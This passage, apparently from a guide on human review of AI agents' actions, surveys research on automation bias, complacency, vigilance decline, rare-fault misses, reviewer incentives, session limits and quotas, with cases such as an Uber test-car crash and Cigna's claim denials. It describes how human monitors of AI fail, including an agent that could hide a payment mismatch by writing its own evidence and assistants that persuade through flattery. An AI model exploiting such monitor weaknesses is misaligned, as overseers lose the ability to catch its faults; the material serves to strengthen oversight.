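| Not confirmed | Delivery: no delivery note found. Change of account: nobody has contacted the supplier. | Automated record check |
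| Automated warning | None. The tool compared the totals but not the account numbers. | The warning tool |
| Options | Pay; reject; hold and ask for more information | – |

The agent's process would look reasonable in a summary: it opened the invoice, compared it with the order and filled in the payment form. The arithmetic is also right, but the money would go to an unfamiliar account, which could be a sign of fraud, and one of the employee's two conditions is unresolved. The reviewer should hold the payment, ring the supplier on the number already on record, and ask the warehouse about the delivery.

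The third option matters because the reviewer doesn't yet know whether the payment is wrong. Harlow Print may really have changed banks. Participants in the first Microsoft study also wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting what the agent proposed.

The payment system should fill in the account numbers and amounts directly from its records. If the agent wrote the evidence section, it could copy the new account number into both places and the mismatch would disappear. The list of assumptions has to come partly from the agent, so the reviewer can't treat it as complete.

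Training for this screen should include a payment with the right total but the wrong account, one with no delivery note, and one where the warning tool flags a valid invoice. It should also include a supplier who really has changed banks, with a record of the phone call that confirmed it, so that the reviewer learns when to approve a payment.

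## Preventing deference to a system that is usually right

A reviewer who has watched an agent pay 200 invoices correctly has good reason to expect the next payment to be correct. Even a well-designed screen is little use if they therefore press "Pay" without reading it.

Psychologists who study automation distinguish two errors people make when they defer to a system. A *commission error* is following a system's wrong advice. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system didn't mention it. In the Harlow Print example, the reviewer makes a commission error if the warning tool reports that the new bank account is genuine and the reviewer then pays a fraudster. The reviewer makes an omission error if the tool reports nothing about the account and the reviewer therefore never compares the numbers.

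In an early experiment, people did worse with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid than without one. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the 80 volunteers were students, and those with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who relied on flight instruments alone.

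A remedy may work for only one of the two errors. In another experiment, Skitka and colleagues trained people about automation bias, which reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Two-person crews made both errors as often as people working alone. The spacecraft experiments showed a similar split between the two errors, since practice with missed alarms didn't help students who later received a wrong diagnosis.

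### Why people stop checking

At least three mechanisms contribute to this deference. It is often called "over-reliance", but Alberdi (2009) argues that the word suggests a single cause and can lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy.

One cause of this deference is reduced attention, which researchers call *complacency*. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people detected far fewer failures when reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently under both conditions. A developer who approves prompts while writing code is therefore more prone to complacency than someone whose only job is to review them, at least until long hours of watching impair the reviewer too.

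Attention can also fail while a person is looking at the right part of the screen. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected cues that hadn't been there. A reviewer's sincere account of what they checked is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

Reviewers also defer because they treat the system as an authority. They read the evidence that contradicts it and decide that the system must be right anyway. A clearer display won't change that, because they have already seen the evidence.

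If an agent is right 999 times in 1,000 and its mistakes are easy to undo, checking every action is a poor use of a reviewer's time. Skipping checks becomes a bad decision when mistakes do serious harm, or when the harm falls on the reviewer's employer rather than the reviewer.

An organisation can get some idea of why a reviewer missed a fault by recording whether they opened the evidence for it. If they didn't, they were probably paying too little attention or trying to save effort. If they opened it and still accepted the item, they may have deferred to the system or misunderstood what they read.

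### Physicians who received wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial to measure automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT. It ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

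*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results:

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct diagnosis as first choice | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

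These averages cover all six cases, so they don't show how large the effect was on the three with errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the other three, its rate of correct diagnoses on the cases with errors was between 54% and 62%, depending on whether the adjusted or the raw difference is used. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the average also includes people the errors couldn't have misled.

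However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT. Physicians who rejected a wrong suggestion still had to solve the case unaided, while the comparison group saw the right answer. Part of the gap therefore comes from lacking good advice, and the trial can't show how much comes from following bad advice. It does show that 20 hours of training didn't fully protect these physicians from bad advice, but without an untrained group it can't show whether the training helped.

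*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) has the missing comparison. Its 46 physicians answered cases both unaided and with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model was a real benefit on average. The cost appears in the cases where physician and model disagreed, and it depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one of the model's cited sources supported its answer:

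| When physician and model disagreed | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |
| Rejected correct advice | 66% | 23% |
| d′ | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| c | −0.9 | 0.6 |

In these values of d′ and c, resisting wrong advice counts as a catch and rejecting correct advice counts as a false alarm. When a source seemed to support the answer, the physicians were much more inclined to accept it and worse at telling good advice from bad. But the physicians rated the sources themselves, and someone already inclined to agree with an answer may rate its sources generously, so the citations may have caused only part of the shift.

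Specialists reading images did much better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and 12 of those 120 (10%) met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction.

An older experiment on mammograms gave a far worse result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

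| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The two imaging studies aren't directly comparable, because the mammogram figures count every incorrect rating that followed a wrong suggestion, while the pathology figure counts only readings that met a strict definition of harm. The mammogram researchers also simulated their AI and chose its errors, whereas the pathology errors came from a real model.

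### Advice that is consistently wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people keep trusting a system that is wrong every time unless someone tells them it is wrong. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time, or never, depending on the group.

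When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, participants couldn't see the assistant's record, so it didn't help them, and the figures were 38% for the helpful assistant and 48% for the unhelpful one.

The questions were difficult. A separate group of 90 students got only 47% of them right, with two options to choose from, so participants had little knowledge to help them spot bad advice. A task expert should do better. But many reviewers, like the participants, are not told when they have accepted a fault, so their trust may stay high after the system gets worse, for example after a model update.

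Conversation was also much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, and flattery was the tactic most often associated with success. A reviewer who doubts an agent's action should therefore check the original records before asking the agent to justify the action.

AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose a model that nearly always answered these questions incorrectly. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model.

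In a later experiment, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, but people with AI gave far fewer correct answers (10% versus 28%). In the payment example, a reviewer uses the "hold and ask for more information" button only if they notice that the question is still open, and a confident answer on the screen can make it look settled.

### What checking costs the reviewer

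As a system's errors become rare, the pay needed to keep people checking its outputs rises sharply, because they spend their effort on outputs that are nearly always correct. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this a contracting paradox, Knowledge at Wharton reports. An organisation may then rationally delay adopting a better system, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

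A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose checking an item costs the reviewer k, in time and effort, and a fault occurs with probability e. The reviewer pays k every time but earns the reward only when there is a fault to catch. Checking is therefore worthwhile for them only if

reward for a catch ≥ k / e

If k is $2, the reward for each catch must be at least $20 when 10% of items are faults, and $200 when 1% are. The average reward per item is $2 in both cases, but each catch costs ten times as much at the lower fault rate. If the average fault does only $150 of damage, checking every item at a 1% fault rate costs more than it saves, so it is sensible for a reviewer to skip the checks.

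The formula assumes that a check always finds the fault. If checks find only half of the faults, the reward has to double to $400. The formula also assumes that the reviewer knows the fault rate and cares only about expected earnings. Professional pride would lower the necessary reward, and a dislike of uncertain income would raise it, because at a 1% fault rate a reviewer will often check 100 items and earn nothing.

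The organisation must also be able to tell when a reviewer has stopped something that was actually unsafe. If it pays for every stopped item, the reviewer can earn the most by stopping everything. A fixed salary avoids that problem, but a reviewer who never looks earns the same as one who does. Penalties for missing unsafe items work only if someone later discovers the misses.

Bastani and Cachon recommend systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, which can lower the cost of finding each fault. Suppose 1,000 items contain ten faults and each check costs $2. Checking every item costs $2,000, or $200 per fault. If all ten faults fall within 100 items that the reviewer can recognise as risky, checking only those costs $200, or $20 per fault. The saving disappears if the system starts failing on the other 900.

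Marcoccia and colleagues tested real money, though in small amounts. In their fourth experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and received nothing for declining:

| | Declined to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
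| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

With money at stake, people asked the AI for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They followed it less and got more answers right, but still did much worse than people who had no AI. The experiment can't rule out that larger stakes would have had a larger effect.

### Making the reviewer accountable

An organisation can also hold the reviewer accountable for each decision. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, studied this in six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of whom worked in retail. In the first, participants checked four AI-written social media posts for a clothes shop against the shop's details. Two posts were wrong, including one that said the shop was open around the clock. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager. Others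 read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look.

People who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and those who did were more likely to accept the incorrect posts. A one-point rise in complacency multiplied the odds of accepting the "open around the clock" post by about 1.75. Complacency had no clear association with accepting the two correct posts, which suggests that complacent people were worse at telling correct posts from incorrect ones, rather than more willing to accept any post.

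This is weaker support for accountability than it first appears. The analysis used how accountable people said they felt, which the researchers didn't assign at random, and complacency was also self-reported. In the three experiments that recorded a decision to accept or reject, felt accountability had no significant direct effect on that decision, only a small indirect effect through complacency. In the third experiment, the strict instructions raised felt accountability by 2.8 points. By the paper's estimates, a person with a 50% chance of accepting the wrong email under the strict instructions would have had about a 57% chance under the lax ones.

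In Mosier and colleagues' study, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful to begin with. Telling reviewers that they are responsible is easy, but an organisation shouldn't expect that alone to improve their performance much.

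In the later experiments by Le and Kunz, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when people had both a complex procedure and several other urgent tasks. More complacent people were less willing to oversee the AI's output when their work depended on a team, but not when they worked independently, which favours naming one responsible person.

The last experiment compared two kinds of accountability. Participants handled a warranty claim for a television, and the AI's letter blamed the customer's power supply although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the set. More complacent participants were more inclined to use wrong output when they expected the company to judge them on following its procedure, but not when they expected it to judge them on the result.

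If reviewers are judged on results and fear blame for every miss but not for delays, they have a reason to stop sound work.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers can guard against being drawn towards an AI's answer by forming their own judgement before they see it. Two studies of diagnosis support this. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding for themselves. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, but they were more easily misled when its output came early and with little help in interpreting it.

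Making their own judgement first doesn't always stop people from deferring to an assistant. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, everyone answered the questions before talking to the assistant, but when they received no feedback, an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them about half the time.

The main drawback is the extra time, because the reviewer does the task once alone and then again with the AI's answer. That may be acceptable for a radiologist reading a scan, but it would remove most of the benefit of using the AI for someone checking a 2,000-line program. Faas and colleagues' graders regraded every answer and ran out of time because their schedule didn't allow for the extra work.

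In a quicker version, the reviewer writes down what a correct result must satisfy before opening the result. The reviewer of the Harlow Print payment could note the amount on the order and the account on record, then look at the agent's proposal. This takes a minute and also helps with omission errors, because the list comes from the task and doesn't depend on what the system reports. No study described here has tested this version, so an organisation should compare catch rates with and without it.

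### Prompts that force deliberation

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes someone think before they can continue. Ghosh and colleagues compared two in a study of people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts. One group answered questions about what the AI's plan assumed (Assumptions). A second answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different (WhatIf). A third group answered both kinds, and a fourth answered neither.

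The paper reports that the Assumptions prompt reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Combining it with the WhatIf prompt brought no further benefit and may have done harm. However, participants thought WhatIf was more helpful, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a prompt.

These results need confirmation because the study's statistical model may contain a coding mistake. Earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, supports the general idea. It found that forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that people tended to dislike the most effective forcing functions.

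A reviewer who dislikes a forced question and sees it 50 times a day may learn to type anything that closes the box. The question is more likely to work if it appears only on high-risk items and requires a specific answer. For the supplier payment, a reviewer can easily answer yes to "Have you considered the risks?" without thinking. To answer "Which account did we pay last time?", they have to open the record, and the software can check their answer.

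### Showing how likely the answer is to be right

Reviewers could save effort if they knew which outputs to distrust. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that tested ways to signal this to 72 physicians trained in AI. They evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

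The rating was the average from three language models of different families, so it was closer to a second opinion than to ChatGPT's own confidence, which may be why it helped. The researchers had inserted the errors by hand, and other models could recognise them, but a natural error that several models share could get a green light. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them made the difference.

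Confidence scores don't always help. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed the researcher Alex Moehring about an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists received an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident, but less accurate than without it when it was uncertain. Tools like this one classify images or statements and don't generate text.

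Moehring attributes part of the harm to double counting. The radiologist's judgement and the AI's score are based on the same X-ray, so a shadow that influences both is one piece of evidence, but the radiologists treated the score as independent confirmation. A reviewer can make the same mistake with an automated warning about something they have already noticed. Showing the evidence behind each score makes the overlap easier to see.

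### Rejecting sound work

The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. It was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet on average their accuracy didn't improve when they had it. In a companion experiment, fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information.

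Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on this *algorithm aversion* found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Adding a person to double-check an AI that outperformed people lowered overall performance. Organisations would usually choose experts as reviewers, so they can't assume that deference is the only risk.

A remedy for deference can make reviewers wrongly stop more sound items. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of faults and stops 5% of sound items, and an accountability scheme raises those rates to 70% and 15%. With ten faults in 1,000 items, the reviewer catches one more fault and wrongly stops 99 more sound items. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguish faulty items from sound ones, falls from 1.9 to 1.6. The physician trials in Pakistan can't show whether such a change occurred, because their published averages combine cases with faulty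 advice and cases with sound advice.

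## Setting workload and session length when faults are rare

Reviewers also miss faults when they don't particularly trust the system. They may have been at the screen for too long, faults may be so rare that they no longer expect one, or the prompts may be repetitive. Rest only partly solves these problems, though people tend to call them all fatigue.

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection as a session goes on. The *low-prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones, and it affects even a person who has just started. *Habituation* is a weakening response to something that recurs, such as an approval prompt. It depends on how many prompts a person has seen, so it could carry over from one day to the next.

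These effects are hard to tell apart in practice. When the dangerous command came after 50 or more prompts, Anthropic's testers caught it about 5% of the time instead of 17%. By then they had worked for longer, seen more prompts, and had more reason to think that a dangerous command would never come.

### Mackworth's clock experiments

In 1948, N. H. Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of vigilance. People watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in steps and reported the occasional double step. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, Mackworth found a robust fall in detection after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the fall. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

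The review also shows results from three laboratories that used about 30 targets an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

These figures don't transfer directly to someone who reviews invoices or code. An invoice stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose mind drifts for ten seconds can still go back to the account number, whereas someone watching Mackworth's clock could miss a double step entirely. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for screening, where experts look at an image until they choose to move on. Someone watching an agent work in real time may not get a second look, so Mackworth's half hour is a better guide for that job.

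### Lower sensitivity, a higher criterion or a wandering mind

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why detection falls. In that year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people wanted more evidence before reporting a target (a rise in the criterion), while J. Mackworth and Taylor concluded that people became worse at telling targets from non-targets (a fall in sensitivity).

Differences in pace might explain the conflict, but two studies of fast tasks count against this. Participants responded every five seconds in Mackworth and Taylor's study, and about once a minute or less in Broadbent and Gregory's, so some early researchers proposed that sensitivity (d′) falls in fast tasks and the criterion shifts in slow ones. Broadbent and Gregory later found no fall in d′ when they showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds, and Baddeley and Colquhoun found none in 1969 with a display every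 two seconds.

Jerison and Pickett suggested another explanation, also in 1963: people sometimes stop attending to the display. In the usual calculations, such lapses look like a mixture of the other two causes. Suppose a reviewer starts a session with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the catch rate later falls to 56%:

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
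| Start of the session | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Later, if only the criterion has risen | 56% | 1% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Later, if only sensitivity has fallen | 56% | 17% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Later, if the reviewer accepts 30% of items without looking | 56% | 3.5% | 2.0 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the reviewer judges as well as ever when they look, but d′ has fallen and c has risen.

Rare false alarms make the causes harder to separate. If a reviewer wrongly stops two of 200 sound items in the first hour, the false-alarm rate has little room to fall, so a rise in the criterion may look like a loss of sensitivity. The review cites the low false-alarm rates in many experiments as one reason to doubt that sensitivity falls at all. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* reanalyses attention-test results from 553 people and points to the criterion and lapses. It responds to an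 experiment with 99 young adults that found signs of both these causes and of a loss of sensitivity.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If the criterion has risen, giving feedback on missed faults or making it easier to stop an item may help without changing the hours. If sensitivity has fallen, a rest or a slower pace is more promising. For lapses, the remedy is to interrupt the work or add a step that nobody can complete without looking, such as entering the account number from the supplier's record.

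An organisation can use its logs to find lapses by reviewers. For example, a reviewer who approved a two-page document in three seconds didn't read it, even if their d′ is high.

### Rare faults and the fresh reviewer

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people are very inaccurate at tasks like finding a knife in luggage when the targets are rare. In their artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when 50% did, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when no more than 10% of searches contain one.

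Time on the task can't fully explain why people miss rare targets. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two types of target whose combined rate stayed constant. They missed more of whichever type was rarer in that session, even though they had watched for both equally long.

The rarity of each type of fault therefore matters as well as the overall base rate. Players of the smartphone game Airport Scanner search luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, they spotted 92% of appearances by items that were in more than 1% of searches, but 27% of appearances by the 30 items that were in less than 0.15%. The underlying study, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, draws on millions of searches. Some of the rare items may also be harder to see, which may explain part of the gap.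 If 1% of an agent's actions are faults, and the faults are of 20 kinds, a reviewer will see most kinds about as rarely as players saw those 30 items.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite experiments in which trained radiologists and US airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. Reported miss rates at work are as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but those figures also reflect other difficulties, such as hidden weapons and poor images.

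Evidence from AI-assisted image reading doesn't settle how much the rarity of wrong suggestions matters there. Wrong suggestions were much rarer in the lung pathology study than in the mammogram experiment, yet the pathology specialists resisted them better than the mammogram readers did. We would expect the opposite if only rarity mattered, but the two studies aren't directly comparable.

### Why rare targets are hard to rescue

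People who rarely find anything tend to give up each search sooner and to want more evidence before reporting a target. Consistent with this, Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity typically lowers both catches and false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 participants' searches when 10% or 50% of displays contained a target, and they attribute most of the misses to wandering attention.

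Some misses happen because a person who has answered "nothing here" hundreds of times presses the usual button before they have finished looking. In one experiment, observers caught such mistakes when they could correct their last response. An approval screen could hold each approved action for a few seconds and include a button to withdraw the approval. Nobody has shown that this helps reviewers catch more unsafe actions by AI agents, but it would take little effort to try.

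Many of the obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues list several:

- An eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. They didn't search more thoroughly.
- Researchers made people wait before they could respond, and the effect remained.
- Researchers split each display into two halves and showed them one after the other. This didn't help either.
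- Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones.

Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target did remove the effect, but this amounts to a false alarm whenever there is no target. When researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

Adding known targets has worked better, which is one reason to use planted faults. An organisation's other main option is to change which items the reviewer sees.

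### Session length, breaks and rotation

The evidence on breaks is old and comes mostly from people watching for brief signals. The table lists it alongside Uber's rules for the people who supervised its self-driving test cars.

| Work | Break or limit | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for double steps (Mackworth) | Half-hour break or telephone call | Reduced or removed the fall in detection |
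| Watching for double steps while responding to lights (Jenkins, 1958) | 30 seconds every 5 minutes | Markedly reduced the fall in detection and the slowing of responses |
| Watching for targets for 40–50 minutes (McCormack, 1958) | An interruption after 40 minutes | Faster responses, especially after a longer interruption |
| Supervising a test car, before March 2018 | 20 to 40 minutes after at most 4.5 hours' driving | None |
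| Supervising a test car, from December 2018 | A break after 2 hours and at most 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat | None |

For someone who watches a running agent, half an hour is a reasonable first limit, after which they take a break or someone else takes over. This figure comes from monitoring work, so it may not suit someone who checks finished items at their own pace. They could still start with half-hour sessions and breaks of a few minutes, and the organisation could lengthen the sessions if catch rates don't fall towards the end. Jenkins's result suggests that short, frequent interruptions may give much of the benefit of long ones, though an interruption halfway through a complicated contract could make the reviewer lose their place.

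Sensors are unlikely to show when a reviewer needs a break. *Looks Fine to Me* also reports physiological measurements, which varied greatly between participants but little within the same person. It suggests that any sensor-based aid may need adjusting to each individual.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls for rotation policies that protect attention, and for training in the signs of fatigue. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends rotating reviews among teams and naming a weekly "AI skeptic" who looks for errors. Neither source tested rotation in a trial. Rotation should help with the vigilance decrement because a fresh reviewer takes over, but that reviewer faces the same rare faults and may know less about the task. Alternatively, one person could switch between reviewing and other work.

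### The safety operator in Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with one operator in the driver's seat struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. Uber had designed it to hold back emergency braking and rely on the operator to take over. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

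Long hours don't explain the crash. The operator was about two and a half hours into her shift but had spent only about 45 minutes of it driving or supervising the car, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about a quarter of an hour into the drive, so her inattention wasn't limited to the end of a long watch. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Neither Uber's break rules at the time nor the stricter ones it later adopted would have required a break before the crash.

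The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and it also blamed Uber. The company had cameras on its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, partly to run more cars.

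The crash shows that a lone monitor can stop watching well within the permitted hours without the organisation noticing. The report on it doesn't count the hazards that operators faced and caught, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens. But the problem wasn't limited to one person, since Uber's occasional video checks found 18 other operators breaking its phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018.

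One crash isn't enough to tell whether the operator was complacent or decided to ignore the rules, and vigilance experiments mostly study people who are trying to do the task. The crash also doesn't prove that a second operator would have prevented the death. When Uber resumed testing, it went back to two operators and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and alerts a supervisor. That system can detect a driver looking at a phone, but not one who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

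### How many items fit into a day

A daily quota also sets how closely the reviewer can look. At the average times in *Looks Fine to Me*, 10.8 minutes when participants resolved a silent fault and 5.8 when they missed it, six hours of reviewing allows:

360 ÷ 10.8 ≈ 33 items, or 360 ÷ 5.8 ≈ 62 items

A quota of 60 leaves six minutes per item, close to the average time spent when a fault was missed. The reviewer could still catch faults at that pace, since the longer time included repairs and some items need only a glance. But if the reviewer inspects 20 items closely, at 10.8 minutes each, only 3.6 minutes remain for each of the other 40.

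Breaks reduce the total further. If reviewers take a five-minute break every half hour, they spend 300 minutes of a six-hour day reviewing, enough for about 28 items at the longer review time or 52 at the shorter one.

These times come from small Python exercises, so an organisation has to measure its own. Other work can take much longer to review. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who needs 11 hours to verify them. At that rate, a reviewer working six hours a day would verify about one set every two days, however many the agent produced.

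A small difference between two AI systems can also change the number of reviewers needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed a person to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. If each system produced 200 items a day, the first would send about 59 to a person and the second about 78. A reviewer who takes 5.8 minutes per item could finish the 59 in a day but not the 78.

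The organisation should therefore use the time a proper check takes to work out how many items one person can handle. If more arrive, it can hire another reviewer, send fewer items for review or slow the agent down. Asking the reviewer to take more care under the same quota doesn't give them more time.

### The pace of claim reviews at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a process called PxDx at the US health insurer Cigna. Software compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags the claim if the two don't match, and a company doctor signs the denial. According to documents the two news organisations reviewed, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told them that it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

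At that average, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. According to the documents, a single doctor made 121,000 of the denials in two months. At one minute each, those would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

Cigna disputes the account and told the reporters it was "incorrect" to say the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) said PxDx is software that matches codes and doesn't use AI. Cigna also says it uses the process only for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients have been treated. By its account, the software approves 94% of these claims automatically, and medical directors review the ones whose codes don't match. Its reply doesn't give a different figure for the time per claim. When members sued, Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case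 and called the article "misleading and inflammatory" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*).

If the reported pace is right, the doctors had no time to open patients' files, so their signatures provided almost no independent check. However, an average of 1.2 seconds across batches doesn't show how long anyone looked at a particular claim, and confirming that two codes don't match takes far less time than making a medical judgement. A former executive who helped create the process also said doctors weren't meant to review these claims, so the figure isn't evidence that they were tired or bored.

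The pace also doesn't show how many denials were wrong. At least one was wrong, since an outside doctor found that a $350 vitamin D test was medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid for it. The company had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so its doctors would rarely have learned of a mistake, though they received a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

### Which items should reach a person

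Sending a reviewer more actions to check can lead them to catch fewer unsafe ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares an automated guard that sends a person five of a coding agent's actions a day with one that sends 500. It argues that the second can have the worse outcome because each request uses up attention and pushes the person towards approving by reflex. The paper's results come from modelling on real scored data, with no human reviewers.

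Sending the reviewer fewer actions helps only if the guard selects enough of the faults. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them faults. A selective guard sends the reviewer five actions, four of which are faults, and the reviewer catches 80% of those, or 3.2 a day. If the guard sent all 500, the reviewer would have to catch more than 32% of the ten faults to do better. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, which would mean 1.4 faults a day. But if only one of the selective guard's five actions is a fault, the reviewer catches 0.8 a day, and sending everything is better even at the testers' low rate. An organisation therefore needs to know how many faults its guard misses before it cuts the number of prompts.

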